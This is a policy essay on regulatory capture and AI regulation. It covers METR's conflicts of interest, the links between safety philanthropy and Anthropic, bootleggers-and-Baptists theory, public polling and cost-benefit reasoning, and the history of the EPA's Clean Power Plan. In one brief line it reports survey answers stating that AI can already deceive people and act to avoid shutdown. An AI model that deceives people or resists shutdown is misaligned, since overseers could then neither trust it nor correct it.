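People can make a true accusation for selfish reasons. Entrepreneurs who wanted to start a trunk airline in the 1960s would have gained from calling the Civil Aeronautics Board captured, but they would also have had a strong case, because the board was approving no new ones. The losing side may even have the best evidence, because it knows which of its arguments the officials ignored. An accuser's stake is a good reason to distrust an accusation made without evidence, but it matters much less when anyone can check the facts.

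Many of METR's critics oppose regulation altogether, but Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, suspects that Anthropic's plan to admit METR's evaluators could be a way to avoid real oversight. His evidence includes METR's disclosure that some of its staff "have strong social ties to employees of AI companies". METR also works from a shared research centre that hosts some AI company employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with similar ties would have to withdraw from an audit. He adds that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could revoke METR's authority at any time.

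Curi also reports that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety expert who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation, and that an Anthropic employee had just moved to METR. METR replied that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. AI companies and safety officials say the field has always been small and that people who have worked at the leading companies are well suited to evaluating their models. Other candidates also have ties. Booz Allen, a defence and technology contractor, already evaluates AI systems for clients and has a commercial interest in keeping them.

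These facts don't show that METR has ever softened a finding, but they are a sound reason not to treat it as a substitute for a government inspector. That would be true even if everyone who repeated them owned shares in a rival AI company. The facts also support Gyges's worry that an AI company could control its evaluators better than they support the Foundation for Freedom Online's worry that the evaluators are trying to control the AI companies.

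## The view that safety philanthropy serves AI companies

Gyges's worry about METR is part of a broader suspicion that the AI industry, rather than safety advocates, is capturing regulators, and that the advocates are helping it, knowingly or not. People who hold this view disagree about what the companies gain. Some expect strict rules that shut out smaller competitors. Others expect weak rules, reasoning that a movement that depends on the industry's money won't ask for anything that would seriously hurt the industry.

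### Baptists and bootleggers

In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), the economist Bruce Yandle described how moral campaigners and profit-seekers can want the same rule. His example is the American laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists lobbied for the laws because they disapproved of drinking. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported them because the laws shut down their legal competitors for the day. Regulators were content too, since the laws were easy to administer.

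Yandle had joined the federal Council on Wage and Price Stability in 1976, where he reviewed proposed regulations and hoped to teach regulators some economics. Many of them already knew quite a bit. He was more surprised that industry representatives didn't always oppose costly rules, and that some feared he would succeed in getting rid of those rules.

Stigler argued that industries acquire regulation for their own benefit, and Yandle's theory helps explain why the public accepts it. In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), Yandle argues that lasting social regulation needs both Baptists and bootleggers. The Baptists give politicians a respectable reason to act, and the bootleggers pay some of the political costs out of the profits they expect. The Baptists also watch for violations, so the bootleggers don't have to.

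Yandle examines the details of a rule to see who profits from it. Bootleggers like a ban on legal alcohol sales on Sundays, but they would never support a ban on Sunday drinking, which would ruin their own trade. The details also mattered in a 1977 American law that required every new coal-fired power plant to install expensive scrubbers to clean its smoke, even if it burned clean coal. Most environmental groups celebrated, and so did producers of high-sulphur coal in the eastern states, because power companies now had less reason to switch to cleaner coal from the west.

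Yandle's other example is the northern spotted owl. In the early 1990s, restrictions to protect it closed more than five million acres of federal forest to logging and raised lumber prices. The timber company Weyerhaeuser had to limit logging on 320,000 acres of its own land, but its quarterly earnings rose by 81% to $86.6 million. Profit alone wouldn't prove capture, but Yandle also cites a newspaper report that Weyerhaeuser employed biologists to search for owl habitat on land it didn't own, which is the kind of deliberate act that Carpenter and Moss's third test requires.

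Sincere advocates acting alone would probably leave a different pattern. Applied to AI, the contrast might look like this:

| | Advocates and companies want the same rule | Advocates act alone |
|---|---|---|
| What the rule limits | Who may build or sell AI | Dangerous systems, whoever builds them |
| Who bears most of the cost | Newcomers | The companies with the most powerful systems |
| Who pays for the campaign | Partly the companies that expect to profit | People who believe in the cause |
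| What happens when leading companies object | The rule usually fails | Advocates keep pressing for it |

Safety advocates can support a rule that benefits the leading AI companies without acting on those companies' behalf. Robin Hanson argued that sincere advocates may prefer a few closely watched companies, so they might support limits on newcomers without any help from industry. A rule that treats all companies equally can also favour large ones by accident. If compliance costs $20 million, that is 0.1% of revenue for a company with $20 billion, but half for a start-up with $40 million. The most informative cases are therefore those where advocates and the leading companies want different things.

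### Andreessen's use of the theory

Marc Andreessen applied the theory to AI in a 2023 essay on the website of his venture capital firm, Andreessen Horowitz. Like Sacks, he invests in start-ups and so has a stake in the argument. He accepts that some people truly believe AI could kill everyone, and calls them Baptists. He thinks the bootleggers use them as cover and win protection from competition, even when the Baptists are right.

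Andreessen's main evidence is the Dodd-Frank Act, the American banking reform of 2010. Reformers wanted to break up the banks that were "too big to fail", but he says the same banks are now much larger. He concludes that the banks took over the reform. But their growth doesn't show that they wanted the law or that it made them grow.

Andreessen also counts many advocates as bootleggers, arguing that universities, think tanks and activist groups pay them to attack AI. This stretches Yandle's term, because a bootlegger profits from the rule itself, while a salaried researcher gets paid whether or not a law passes and might even lose her job if the law solved the problem. By Andreessen's standard, the paid staff of a think tank that campaigns against regulation would be bootleggers too. The term best fits AI evaluators who would earn fees from compulsory inspections.

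Andreessen himself says that impugning people's motives isn't enough, and he then disputes the advocates' arguments. The financial ties between safety philanthropy and AI companies still need explaining, because they are much closer than any between Baptists and bootleggers, who had no need to meet.

### Ties between funders and companies

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy (2017), now Coefficient Giving, recommended a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a nonprofit. Under the arrangement Holden Karnofsky, the foundation's executive director, joined OpenAI's board and shared oversight of its safety and governance work with one other board member. The foundation disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky. Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

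The Amodeis later left OpenAI and founded Anthropic with several colleagues. According to the website Neuron Makers, Anthropic announced its first large funding round, of $124 million, in May 2021. Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers behind Skype and a funder of work on existential risk, led the round, and Moskovitz was among the investors.

Another early investor in Anthropic was FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange run by Sam Bankman-Fried, who also funded efforts to reduce the danger from AI. Fortune (2025) reports that FTX invested $500 million. After the exchange collapsed, the sale of its stake brought in $884 million, which went toward repaying customers.

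Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021, and by February 2025 he was working for Anthropic, where his wife, Daniela Amodei, is president. He had already acknowledged in an interview that the couple owned Anthropic shares and that his conflict of interest over the company could hardly be greater.

Moskovitz dealt with his own conflict of interest by giving his foundation, Good Ventures, the Anthropic shares that Bass described. A foundation has to use its assets for charity, so Moskovitz can't spend any gains from the shares on himself. But Good Ventures still has more to give away when Anthropic prospers. On Bass's figure, a rule that cut the share price by a tenth would cost the foundation about $770 million, including money it might have given to the groups that campaigned for the rule. If Good Ventures sold the shares, the amount it could give away would no longer depend on how well Anthropic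 does.

### The donations still to come

Anthropic's founders and staff may soon give away far more than safety groups have received so far. Fortune (2026) reported in June that the seven co-founders of the company, then valued at $965 billion, had pledged 80% of their wealth. The pledges aren't legally binding.

Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe expected stock market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI to create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets, according to *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026). Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, told Smith that donors who spent 10% of these assets each year would give away roughly $40 billion, or four to five times as much as the Gates Foundation. Forbes made a lower estimate of about $300 billion over several years, according to Fortune (2026). Americans gave $617.2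 billion to all charities in 2025, so an extra $40 billion a year would increase giving by more than 6%.

The $40 billion projection assumes that both companies list their shares. Anthropic has since done so, but how much its donors can give still depends on the share price and how much they sell. TNW concludes that "independent scrutiny of frontier AI is becoming a derivative of frontier AI valuations", meaning that evaluators' budgets may rise and fall with the share prices of the companies they examine. Berger told Smith that Redwood Research and similar groups clearly wouldn't exist without philanthropy.

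Much of this money will probably go to causes unrelated to AI policy. A recent campaign for FarmKind, which raises money to help farm animals, brought in $2.3 million, and its organisers held dinners at AI companies to discuss factory farming. But even a small share of the total could transform AI safety. If donors gave 5% of the $40 billion to safety groups, those groups would receive $2 billion a year, as much as Coefficient Giving expected to spend on all its causes in 2026.

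Smith expects most of the money to pass through the OpenAI Foundation and Coefficient Giving, which Anthropic's executives favour. The OpenAI Foundation owns about a quarter of OpenAI, so its budget depends directly on the company's success.

The founders' pledges reduce their personal interest in weak rules but give their future grantees a larger one. Suppose a founder owns shares worth $10 billion and has promised to donate 80% of them. If a strict law lowers the share price by 10%, the founder personally loses $200 million and the future grantees lose $800 million.

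### What happens after a corporate grant

*Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2021) measured how gifts from companies affect what nonprofits tell American regulators. The study matched the tax records of corporate foundations with comments on federal rules from 2003 to 2016. Its data include 16,008 comments from 892 large companies and 52,488 from 11,002 nonprofits that had received a grant from at least one corporate foundation.

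A nonprofit was 76% more likely to comment on the same rule as a company if it had received a grant from the company's foundation in the previous year. The researchers allowed for the fact that some companies and nonprofits always have similar interests. They also used software to compare the wording of the comments, giving more weight to unusual words. The results were small but mostly pointed the same way:

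| Comparison | How much closer the wording was, as a share of a standard deviation |
|---|---|
| Company and recent grantee, against other pairs commenting on the same rule | 4.7% |
| The same company and nonprofit, against their own comments at other times | 6.1% |
| Similar companies and nonprofits writing to the same agency | 3.2% |
| The agency's discussion of its final rule and the company's comment, when a recent grantee had also commented | 16% |

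A standard deviation measures how much something typically varies, so even 16% of one is a modest shift. The 6.1% and 3.2% estimates are less certain than the others. The last result suggests that agencies paid more attention to a company when a nonprofit it had funded also commented. It doesn't show that the rule changed, because the researchers compared the company's comment with the agency's published reasoning, not with the legal text.

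Bertrand and colleagues offer two explanations. Companies may be buying comments, or they may be helping nonprofits that already agree with them to speak up. Some cases look like purchases. Florida Power and Light gave $225,000 to the Florida conference of the NAACP, the civil rights organisation, which then sent regulators comments copied word for word from the utility's lobbying material. The regulators cited the comments when they cut the state's energy-efficiency goals by 90%.

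The statistical evidence is less clear. A nonprofit's wording became more similar to the company's after a grant, and grants that came after the comments did not reliably predict similar wording, so a shared long-term outlook is a less likely explanation. But the researchers also found that a grant didn't bring the nonprofit's tone any closer to the company's. They use this result to rule out the possibility that the two used similar words to say opposite things. It is also a reason to doubt that grants generally changed nonprofits' opinions.

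Even if the more innocent explanation is correct, a regulator who doesn't know about a grant may treat the nonprofit's comment as independent support for the company's view.

One of the paper's examples also complicates Andreessen's story about banking reform. In 2010 Bank of America gave $150,000 to the Greenlining Institute, a nonprofit that promotes affordable housing and credit. The next year both asked regulators to loosen a mortgage rule under the Dodd-Frank Act, though the paper doesn't accuse either of deception. The bank was trying to weaken the reform, whereas a bootlegger would have wanted a strict rule that its smaller rivals couldn't afford to follow.

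In an earlier study, *Tax-Exempt Lobbying* (2020), Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues estimated that 6.3% of corporate charitable giving may be politically motivated. That would be two and a half times what companies gave through political action committees, which donate to candidates, and about a third of what they spent on federal lobbying.

### Whether personal fortunes have the same effect

Most of the AI money comes from individuals, and Bertrand and colleagues had to leave out large personal gifts by executives because they couldn't trace them. They suspect companies use such channels for the influence they most want to hide. We therefore can't infer directly from their results how Moskovitz's money or the Anthropic founders' money affects the groups that receive it.

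There are reasons to expect a similar effect from safety philanthropy. Donors who own shares in an AI company gain when the company does, and several of the largest donors run Anthropic. Bertrand and colleagues also found a stronger link between grants and comments in industries dominated by a few firms, as advanced AI is.

But a company controls its corporate foundation, while thousands of employees choose their own causes, and some may want to restrain their employer. Open Philanthropy was also funding work on AI risk years before Anthropic existed, so the shares can't explain why it took up the subject, though they could influence what it does now. Bertrand and colleagues found tentative evidence that grants had less effect on whether research and policy groups commented, and many AI safety organisations are groups of this type. Officials can also discount a group's advice if they know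 who funds it, and journalists have reported widely on the ties between safety groups and AI companies.

A direct test would compare what AI safety groups told regulators before and after they received money from people with shares in AI companies. It would need reliable records of personal gifts, which donors don't have to publish.

### When advocates oppose the companies

The best evidence against this view is that safety advocates have pressed for rules that leading companies opposed. In 2024 the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that had received Open Philanthropy grants, co-sponsored SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety precautions for the largest AI models. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, so it would have exempted most start-ups,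 whereas a large company using regulation to limit competition would have wanted rules that burdened them.

Anthropic asked for changes to SB 1047 and then cautiously supported the amended version, so a critic could still suspect that advocates were serving Anthropic in particular. But in October 2026, safety groups criticised Anthropic's own draft of a federal AI bill as too weak, which they would have had little reason to do if they merely served the company.

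The dispute doesn't show that the groups are fully independent. They might demand more in public and settle for Anthropic's terms later, and their criticism could make the company look moderate. A better test would be whether the harshest critics lose funding from donors with Anthropic shares over the next few years.

Funders also have conflict-of-interest rules. Open Philanthropy asked employees who investigated grants to disclose any relatives, partners, close friends, former employers or financial supporters with a possible connection to their grants. Its legal team then listed the serious conflicts and the steps each employee had to take.

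Outsiders can't easily check how well this works. Open Philanthropy's *Relationship Disclosure Policy* explains that in August 2017, five months after the OpenAI grant, the foundation generally stopped publishing such relationships. It also removed most earlier disclosures from its website, partly to protect the privacy of staff and grantees. An employee can step aside from a decision about a friend's organisation, but that doesn't address the dependence of the foundation's budget on AI shares, which affects everyone there.

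### Critics who think the movement is too soft

Critics with different perspectives say these ties have made effective altruism too gentle with AI companies. Williams wants "humanists" to lead instead of effective altruists. *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026), an article in the socialist magazine *Jacobin*, argues that a movement that promised to help distant strangers increasingly gives its money to its own members.

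Some effective altruists share the concern. They point out that Anthropic tends to hire people who already believe in its approach, and who then learn about AI safety from colleagues and friends who also hold Anthropic shares. When these employees donate, they will probably prefer groups that test Anthropic's models or improve its safety policies to groups that want to halt its work. Over time, the groups that suit the company grow and the others struggle, without anyone having to give an order. These critics compare this with a drug company that funds the institute evaluating its drugs. The researchers may be honest and the drugs may be good, but the institute would risk its funding by finding that a drug doesn't work.

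An obvious reply is that people normally fund what they believe in, and that Anthropic's staff disagree among themselves. Critics answer that even a modest tendency in one direction would be enough to change which groups survive. One critic proposes checking after five years whether the concern was justified. It would look justified if money from Anthropic shares made up more than 40% of safety groups' funding and groups that had called for binding limits on AI companies had grown more slowly than the rest. It would look mistaken if most of the funding came from outside the industry and safety groups' findings had led to binding limits on Anthropic.

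Several of the main safety funders declined to support the Center for AI Policy, which lobbied Congress for federal AI safety legislation. Open Philanthropy told the group that it set an especially high bar for lobbying organisations, because donations to them are politically sensitive and get less favourable tax treatment, and that it had doubts about the group's political skill. The group's director blamed the funders' preference for academic research and their lack of formal criteria for judging applications. He estimated that American AI governance had three researchers for every advocate. That imbalance probably benefits AI companies, which have less to fear from papers than from lobbyists. However, neither the director nor Open Philanthropy attributed the refusal to ties with the companies.

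If donors' preferences slowly deprive the strictest groups of funding, regulation could become weaker without anyone at an AI company having intended it. The case would then fail Carpenter and Moss's third test, however much the companies gained. A deliberate threat to funding would be different. Bertrand and colleagues describe how the coal company Peabody stopped funding the St. Louis branch of the NAACP after it criticised fossil fuels in comments to the EPA. When the branch president asked about the missing grant, the company replied, "We only give money to our friends". The critics within effective altruism don't accuse AI donors of sending such messages, but they think the donors may never need to.

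## Whether safety advocates want what the public wants

Donors who own shares in AI companies may have a reason to prefer gentler advocates, but a group's funding doesn't show whether its demands are good for the public. A group might ask for useful or harmful rules whether it is independent or compromised. Anyone who accuses advocates of capture therefore has to compare the rules those advocates want with some measure of the public interest. The main candidates are majority opinion, the purposes of statutes, and a weighing of costs and benefits.

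### Opinion, statutes and cost-benefit analysis

Polls are the easiest evidence of what a majority wants, but each records opinion at one moment, while the majority standard that Carpenter and Moss describe is based on choices repeated over time. People who answer a poll give up nothing for the policy they endorse, and may never have thought about it before. Most people may have no opinion on technical matters, such as how a company should protect its models from theft.

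Statutes, the measure Carpenter suggested in his ProMarket post, are more reliable because legislators have to agree on a text and then face voters. Courts also have experience comparing an agency's decisions with the law behind them. But a statute is a poor guide when it is vague or older than the technology. A law that requires an agency to prevent "unreasonable" risk doesn't specify how much risk is reasonable, which is usually what advocates and companies are arguing about.

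An AI regulator may have no statute of its own, since a president can set up a testing office by executive order and companies can admit private evaluators by contract. Nobody can then show that the regulator has departed from what Congress intended, because Congress has expressed no intention. A critic could compare a testing office's conduct with the order that created it, but the order is a poor standard if advocates helped to draft it. Congress could supply a better one by authorising the office in statute. About two-thirds of both Democrats and Republicans support authorising the federal AI testing office, according to *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) from the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that wants stronger oversight of AI.

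Cost-benefit analysis compares the estimated harm a rule would prevent with the rule's cost, regardless of what is popular or what Congress has done. Analysts can estimate the harm from a familiar danger such as car crashes using records of past accidents, but no such record exists for a catastrophe that has never happened. The totals can also hide who gains and who loses. Carpenter warns that a set of rules can cost more than it is worth even if no one has captured the regulator.

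### How worried people are

The most quoted poll on AI risk is an online survey of 2,064 American adults that Public First conducted for Politico on 13–15 September 2026. *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reports that 17% thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI could eventually destroy humanity, 20% saw a "significant" risk and 26% a moderate one. Together they make up the 63% that Forlini cites. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that only 22% saw a very small risk or none. People who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 were only somewhat more likely than Donald Trump's voters to see at least a moderate risk, by 70% to 60%.

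Other pollsters got quite different numbers by asking different questions. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, 73% of adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". That is easy to agree with, since people can be somewhat concerned about something they think improbable. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters from 29 May to 3 June in which only 27% thought human extinction because of AI was likely. The fear is common in both polls, but it would be wrong to say that most Americans expect AI to kill them.

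Many people also worry about other dangers. When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. AP-NORC surveyed 2,140 adults from a random panel on 24–28 September. About eight in ten considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. About half gave the same importance to promoting innovation, and slightly fewer to competing with China (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

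### How much priority they give it

In the poll Jain describes, only 6% of voters put AI among their top two issues. A quarter of all voters thought AI was likely to end humanity but still left it off that list, so nearly everyone who expected extinction was more concerned about something else. Political Wire's *Corruption Is Now the Top Voter Issue* (2026) reports a CNBC survey of 1,000 registered voters in which the leading concerns before the November elections were government corruption (36%), food prices (34%), and democracy and petrol prices (23% each). EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports that AP-NORC also found the economy and living costs well ahead of AI.

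Many safety advocates, by contrast, have organised their careers or their giving around AI. That invites the complaint CEI made about NRDC's priorities.

But people can support regulating AI without ranking it as a top issue. Hardly anyone would name aviation safety as a top issue, yet almost everyone wants airlines to keep inspecting their planes. A question about top issues measures what voters want politicians to work on next, so it is relevant when a rule would use up money or attention that voters would rather spend on something else. AI's low ranking also suggests that politicians can ignore the majority's view on it with little political risk, which leaves more of the decision to organised groups on both sides.

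### Support for rules and for a pause

Large majorities want AI safety rules even when pollsters mention that progress might slow. In 2025, Gallup found that 80% of adults wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% preferred faster development. Gallup ran the survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank concerned with American competitiveness that had no obvious reason to want this result. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll, 86% said companies should have to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development.

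In a December 2025 Fox News poll, eight in ten voters favoured careful development over racing to stay ahead of countries like China. They agreed less about who should oversee AI, with 28% preferring the technology industry itself, 26% state governments and 24% Congress. Advocates who campaign for a powerful federal regulator therefore can't claim that most voters have asked for one.

Support for stopping AI development depends heavily on the alternative. The AI Policy Institute surveyed 1,007 likely voters from online panels on 10–11 June 2026 and had them choose between pairs of policies. They preferred a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but preferred mandatory safety standards to the ban by 66% to 21%.

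Support for a pause was highest in Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), on a question that offered no rival option. The survey of 2,000 adults ran from 29 September to 5 October 2025 for the Future of Life Institute, which had called for a six-month pause in 2023. Respondents first read a description of AI that would far exceed human ability, including its "enormous benefits" and "extreme risks" and the claim that many researchers thought it could follow human-level systems within months or even weeks.

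| Poll | What people could choose | Share for a halt |
|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | A temporary ban or mandatory standards | 21% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Four options, including stopping until safety can be evaluated (30%) and slowing down (47%) | 30% |
| Politico, in The Express Tribune, September 2026 | Pausing to reduce risks or continuing for the benefits (31%) | 48% |
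| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | A temporary ban or no regulation | 63% |
| Bryson Gillette, autumn 2025 | Support or oppose an immediate pause until safety is proven | Just under two-thirds |

People who are asked about one proposal at a time can also support proposals that conflict. In Bryson Gillette's survey, 52% of respondents who worked in AI or machine learning supported unrestricted development. Even more of them supported heavily regulated development, so some must have supported both.

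Quinnipiac's question is probably the best guide to how fast the public wants AI to develop, because it offered a middle option. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that Americans in another September poll also wanted to slow development but not stop it. None of these pollsters told people what a slowdown would cost them. A rule that cost $10 billion a year would come to about $75 per American household, and people might well answer differently if they were told that.

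### How advocates' demands compare

Many of the measures safety groups have asked legislators for are popular, including the precautions in SB 1047. The AI Policy Institute's poll found that 71% favoured mandatory safety testing before release and 13% opposed it, and that 65% preferred required government review to voluntary review. The institute has an interest in these results, but polls by Gallup and Quinnipiac point the same way. A critic who thinks such rules are harmful has to argue from costs and benefits rather than from public opinion.

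Advocates who want to halt development at once are in a weaker position. They can cite polls in which nearly half the public or more supports a halt when the alternative is to carry on as before, but not when the alternative is regulation or a slower pace. Still, they are no further from the public than opponents who want to go faster. In the AP-NORC poll, 64% of adults thought AI was developing too fast and 8% thought it was developing too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*).

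Effective altruists have no common programme to compare with these figures. Many of them share the widespread fear that AI could destroy humanity, but they are not demographically representative of the people who feel it. According to the 2024 survey that Forlini cites, about 69% of the movement's members are men, 75% are white and they tend to be young. Men and younger voters were less worried about AI in the AI Policy Institute's poll, where 47% of men felt more concerned than excited, compared with 65% of women, and 41% of voters under 35 did, compared with 73% of those over 65.

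Safety advocates differ from the public most clearly in emphasis. A foundation that spends its AI money on preventing loss of control addresses a danger the public takes seriously, but it may neglect jobs and deliberate misuse, which the public takes at least as seriously. That would be a fair complaint about the foundation's priorities, but it would support a charge of capture only if officials had dropped the public's concerns to pursue the foundation's.

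### One rule, two estimates of the risk

Two people can want exactly the same things and still disagree about whether a rule serves the public. Suppose a rule costs $10 billion a year and removes a tenth of the yearly risk of a catastrophe, and both people value the loss at $50 trillion. If *p* is the yearly risk without the rule, the rule pays for itself when:

0.1 × *p* × $50 trillion > $10 billion

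A tenth of $50 trillion is $5 trillion, so *p* has to be more than $10 billion divided by $5 trillion, or 0.2% a year.

| Yearly risk without the rule | Expected benefit per year | Net result per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $50 billion | Gain of $40 billion |
| 0.2% | $10 billion | Break-even |
| 0.01% | $0.5 billion | Loss of $9.5 billion |

Advocates seem to be performing a public service if you put the risk at 1%, but someone who puts it at 0.01% sees a small group making everyone else pay $10 billion for $500 million worth of safety, and may call that capture.

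Carpenter and Moss's footnote on activists doesn't fit this case, because here everyone values safety equally. The dispute is about a fact that nobody can look up. Carpenter and Moss require that any model of the public interest be possible to prove wrong, and a standard that depends on *p* is hard to prove wrong.

The other numbers are easier to test. If engineers showed that the rule removed only a hundredth of the risk, the break-even point would rise to 2% a year, and even someone who believed in a 1% risk should oppose the rule. If compliance cost $1 billion, the break-even point would fall to 0.02%. The cost should include benefits that the rule delays, such as new medicines. A critic who could measure those would have a much better case than one who traced the advocates' funding.

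The Politico poll can't show which side of the break-even point the public is on, because its answers had no numbers and "eventually" has no deadline. Someone might call a 10% chance of disaster moderate. Spread evenly over 20 years, that is about 0.5% a year, which is enough to justify the rule, but over a century it is about 0.1% a year, which is too low.

A majority can also oppose a rule that passes a cost-benefit test. Suppose 60% of voters put the yearly risk at 0.01% and 40% put it at 1%. Most voters would reject the rule. But an analyst who didn't know which group was right might average their estimates, get about 0.41%, and conclude that the rule was worth twice its cost. If advocates then won the rule, they would have gone against the wishes of most voters, even though the rule helped those voters by the analyst's measure.

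### Future generations and foreigners

Safety advocates often say that they also represent people in other countries and people not yet born, none of whom can vote in American elections. Suppose the $50 trillion loss covers only Americans alive today, about 4% of humanity. If everyone else alive would lose as much per head, and their losses count equally, the total is $1,250 trillion. The break-even risk then falls from 0.2% to 0.008% a year, so the sceptic who put the risk at 0.01% should also support the rule.

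Including future generations makes the calculation much less stable. If analysts count everyone who might ever live, the loss from a disaster becomes so large that almost any rule to prevent it passes, however improbable the disaster, and analysts can't show that an advocate has asked for too much. They usually prevent this by discounting, or giving less weight to later gains and losses. At 3% a year, a dollar of harm a century from now counts as about 5 cents today, compared with 37 cents at 1%. Philosophers and economists have argued about the right rate for decades, so neither advocates nor their critics can take one for granted.

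People who cannot vote may still have real interests, as the abolitionists' case showed. But enslaved people could speak for themselves, and those who escaped did so in speeches and books. Foreigners may not want what American advocates want for them, especially if slower AI development delays a treatment they need, but they can say so, and their governments can negotiate for them. Future people can't correct anyone who claims to speak for them, and opponents of regulation can make that claim too, by arguing that future people would be poorer and sicker if today's governments slowed AI development.

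Elected legislators have a better claim to decide how much future generations should count. Voters already care about their own grandchildren, and Congress can write a wider duty into law. The National Environmental Policy Act, which took effect in 1970, recognises each generation's responsibility as a trustee of the environment for later ones. If advocates persuade Congress openly to accept a burden today for the sake of people in 2150, they have changed the statutory standard by ordinary means. But a critic can fairly say that an agency has departed from its purpose if advocates persuade it to do the same under a law meant to protect present consumers.

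### When advocates help to form the opinion

Safety groups spend a lot of money trying to make people worry about AI. If they succeed and then cite polls to show that the public agrees with them, they are judging themselves by a standard they helped set. Public opinion is still changing. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned about this rose from 42% in 2023 to 61%, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%.

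Advocacy is only one possible cause. People have also used the products, read about layoffs and heard AI executives call their own technology dangerous. The different trends among liberals and conservatives suggest that party loyalty matters too. The Trump administration has been campaigning against the safety groups, and according to Forlini, hostility to AI seems to have grown since that campaign began.

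The publicity of September 2026 had no visible effect on at least one measure of public opinion. In March, 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points in a year, according to Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). When Quinnipiac repeated the question in late September, after Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, the figure was 53%. Support for safety rules was also high in Gallup's survey the year before. An effect is harder to rule out in the Politico poll, which began five days after Coxon resigned and has no earlier reading for comparison.

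Persuasion is a normal part of democracy, and public opinion still counts when advocates have helped shape it. Otherwise no reform movement could have public support. The objection is stronger if the advocates misled people or if their opponents couldn't respond. Advocates of AI regulation have had well-funded opponents and a hostile White House, so the public has heard the other side. Whether the advocates misled anyone has to be judged claim by claim.

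Levine and Forrence's test of what an informed public would support is hard to apply here, because the result may depend on what counts as informed. Bryson Gillette's survey included a quiz on what AI can already do. Of the people who scored highest, 79% considered possible human extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, against 48% of those who scored lowest. But the right answers included that AI can already deceive people and act to avoid being shut down, so anyone who had followed the safety groups' warnings would have been more likely to score well. Daily users of AI know the technology in another way, and 39% of them supported unrestricted development, the same share as among the lowest scorers.

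A fairer test would give people the best arguments from both sides and the cost of a particular rule, then ask them again some months later. The AI Policy Institute did part of this by attaching objections to most of its policy options, and support for federal oversight stayed between 59% and 78% across eight wordings. But the institute chose the objections itself, and an opponent of regulation could run the same poll with different ones.

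## What happened when advocates gained access to environmental and health regulators

Polls and cost estimates can help to judge a rule, but anyone alleging capture must also identify a rule that advocates changed. Environmental and anti-tobacco groups have worked closely with regulators for decades, and their critics have obtained emails, contracts and testimony about that work. With those records, we can apply Carpenter and Moss's three tests to regulators' decisions.

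### The Clean Power Plan

In August 2015, Obama's EPA issued the Clean Power Plan, a rule to limit carbon dioxide from existing power plants. NRDC's role in the rule is CEI's most striking evidence of capture. A New York Times article, *How Environmentalists Drafted Blueprint for Obama Emissions Rule* (2014), traced the design to three NRDC experts, the former EPA lawyers David Doniger and David Hawkins and the climate scientist Daniel Lashof. They began work in November 2010 and produced a 110-page proposal.

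NRDC proposed a separate target for each state instead of one limit for every plant. A state could meet its target in several ways, such as building wind farms, making appliances more efficient or charging plants for their pollution. NRDC spent "a few hundred thousand dollars" on calculations by the same firm the EPA used, to make the plan easier for the agency to adopt. From late 2012, the three men presented it to state regulators, power companies and federal officials, including Joseph Goffman, the EPA's top clean-air lawyer. When the EPA began serious work in autumn 2013, many of the people it consulted asked for something similar. Adam Kushner, a former EPA legal official, told the newspaper that whoever makes the first proposal frames the debate.

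The EPA denied that NRDC had unusual influence and said it had consulted hundreds of groups. Gina McCarthy, its head, told staff that the idea that they had copied one group's proposal was "preposterous". But Power Magazine's *Gina McCarthy's Thin Skin on the Origins of the Obama Greenhouse Regs* (2014) cites a side-by-side comparison in which the EPA's plan was largely identical to NRDC's, though weaker.

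Republican Senate staff then obtained emails between the EPA and NRDC and published many of them in the Environment and Public Works Committee's *Obama's Carbon Mandate* (2015). When a journalist asked in June 2014 whether the idea had come from NRDC, Goffman told the EPA's press office within minutes that NRDC "did not factor into" his office's thinking. That is hard to believe, since Doniger had briefed him on the plan. Senior officials also used private email accounts and met NRDC staff in coffee shops and a park. Michael Goo, a former NRDC lobbyist, ran the EPA's policy office from 2011 to 2013, and a former NRDC lawyer handled the agency's relations with Congress.

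McCarthy ran the EPA's air office in 2010, when the agency settled a lawsuit by promising to write carbon rules. On the day of the settlement, she told an NRDC official, "This success is yours as much as mine", according to *Environmental Collusion*, a press release from the committee's Republicans.

The EPA gave NRDC nearly $1.9 million in grants between 2009 and 2014. The committee did not find that NRDC had paid the EPA.

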